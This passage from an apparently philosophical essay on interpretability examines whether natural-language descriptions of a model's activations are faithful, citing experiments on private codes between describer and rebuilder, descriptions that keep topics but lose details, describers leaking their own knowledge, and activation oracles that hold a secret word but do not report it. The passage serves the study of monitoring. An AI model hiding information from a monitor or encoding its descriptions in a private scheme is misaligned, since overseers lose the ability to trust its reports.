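Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that a good score can't guarantee that the descriptions mean what they seem to mean. Write D for the describer, R for the rebuilder and h for an activation. Let σ be any consistent way of rewriting texts that turns different texts into different texts and can be undone, such as swapping "Lisbon" and "Madrid" wherever they occur. Make the describer apply σ to everything it writes, and make the rebuilder undo σ before it starts. The rebuilt activation is then

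R(σ⁻¹(σ(D(h)))) = R(D(h)),

the same as before. So the cosine is the same too, along with any other score that depends only on how well the pair rebuilds activations.

This closely resembles the permutation argument. In both, a change in one place offsets a change in another, so the total stays the same. Jha and colleagues' first penalty had the same weakness, because a round trip can't reveal a mistake that the return trip corrects.

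But in the permutation argument, the sentences and their truth conditions stay the same, so nobody who uses the language could detect a difference, whereas Denamganaï's rewriting changes which sentences appear on the page, and the people who read them already speak English. If the describer writes "The user is planning a trip to Madrid" about a user who is planning a trip to Lisbon, anyone with the conversation in front of them can see that the sentence is false. The indeterminacy that Davidson called harmless becomes harmful here, because the writer and the reader may be using different schemes.

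In practice, researchers first train the pair on descriptions that another language model has written in ordinary English, so the describer doesn't start from an arbitrary code. That makes ordinary English the most likely result, but the score doesn't penalise the pair for departing from it. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an autoencoder's training with implausible descriptions. Its rebuilt activations captured 68 per cent of the variation in the originals, compared with 70 per cent for the standard version, but judges found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent.

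Denamganaï also tested whether the two halves of an existing autoencoder share a private code. If they did, a rebuilder from a different pair should recover less from the descriptions. With Qwen2.5-7B's autoencoder, it recovered no less. With Gemma-3-12B's, the original rebuilder did 12 percentage points better than the substitute when the test used the original wording of an account of the conversation, but 18 points worse when it used a paraphrase. A private code therefore doesn't explain the main problem he found, which affected both autoencoders.

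### Right conversation, wrong details

That problem concerns what the descriptions leave out. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short, true accounts of it. The model then made false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-travelling". Another language model read the autoencoder's description and had to pick out the true account.

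The rivals' wording sometimes gives them away, so Denamganaï also measured how well the reader did with a description of some other conversation. The gain is

(score with the right description − score with the wrong one) / (1 − score with the wrong one),

where the score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account. For Qwen the two scores were 0.615 and 0.563, so the gain was about 12 per cent. For Gemma it was about 25 per cent. When the reader had the conversation itself, the gain was between 92 and 100 per cent.

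The descriptions did much better when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. With Qwen's descriptions, the reader ranked the right account above 86 per cent of these rivals, where chance would give about half. So the descriptions usually convey what a conversation was about, but they don't reliably convey what happened in it.

The difference between a sentence's topic and its truth conditions is important for a theory of content. "The user asks how to renew a passport" and "The user asks how to cancel a passport" share a topic but have different truth conditions. A description of an activation that fits both equally well identifies what the activation is related to, but not what it represents as being the case. Such a description is closer to a list of active concepts than to the propositions that Chalmers wants in a thought log.

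The describer may not be the only cause of the errors. Denamganaï used one activation from near the end of each conversation, and models often store details at the words that first mention them. A simple probe on the same activation was little better than the describer at separating true accounts from false ones, so the activation may not have contained many of the details in an accessible form.

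A second experiment comes closer to showing that the descriptions themselves lose information. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion. From the activation just before the answer, a probe could distinguish cases where the hint changed the model's answer from cases where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn very little from them about its effect.

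### Whose knowledge the description contains

A description can also include information that didn't come from the activation. The describer is itself a language model, so when it names a country's currency, it may be drawing on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two earlier methods of putting activations into words. On questions about topics such as currencies and athletes' sports, the better method got 64 per cent right with Llama 3, the same score the model got from the original text without any activations.

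They then taught a model facts about invented people with invented nationalities and favourite foods. The describers, which had not been trained on these facts, got none of the answers right. In the reverse experiment, the describer had been trained on the facts and the model under study had not. A faithful describer should have reported none of them, but the better method gave the answer from the describer's training between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the invented foods and countries could only have come from the describer's own training.

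A radical interpreter who follows the principle of charity also starts from her own beliefs, but she stops attributing them to the speaker when his behaviour is evidence against doing so. These describers' outputs still reflected what the describers themselves had learned, even when the activations came from a model that had learned something different. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and did not include natural language autoencoders, so they don't show how often that newer method produces this error.

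The opposite mistake occurs with *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When Denamganaï replaced Gemma's descriptions with an oracle's answers to "Describe this text", the gain was 19 per cent, no better than before. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the word 94 per cent of the time, but one trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35 per cent of the time. A probe could still find the word inside the second oracle, so it had the information but did not report it.

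An interpreter therefore can't treat an oracle's failure to report some content as evidence that a state lacks it, or a describer's fluent sentence as evidence that a state has it. Anthropic's researchers used descriptions from their own method when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but they say the method's most important limitation is that a description can be wrong.

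Interventions would test a description better than the rebuilding score does. Suppose a model reads that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, and the description of its activation includes "Greg is a nurse". An experimenter could swap the two jobs in the model's internal state and generate a new description. If the description changes to "Greg is a physicist", and the model now sends Greg's post to the physics department, then the wording depends on the same state that guides the model's behaviour. To make sure that the describer isn't relying on its own knowledge, the experimenter could use invented jobs.

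Such a test would rule out a describer that had swapped "nurse" and "physicist", because its description wouldn't match where the post went. It wouldn't rule out a permutation that reinterpreted the names, jobs and departments together, but that permutation would apply equally to the experimenter's own notes.
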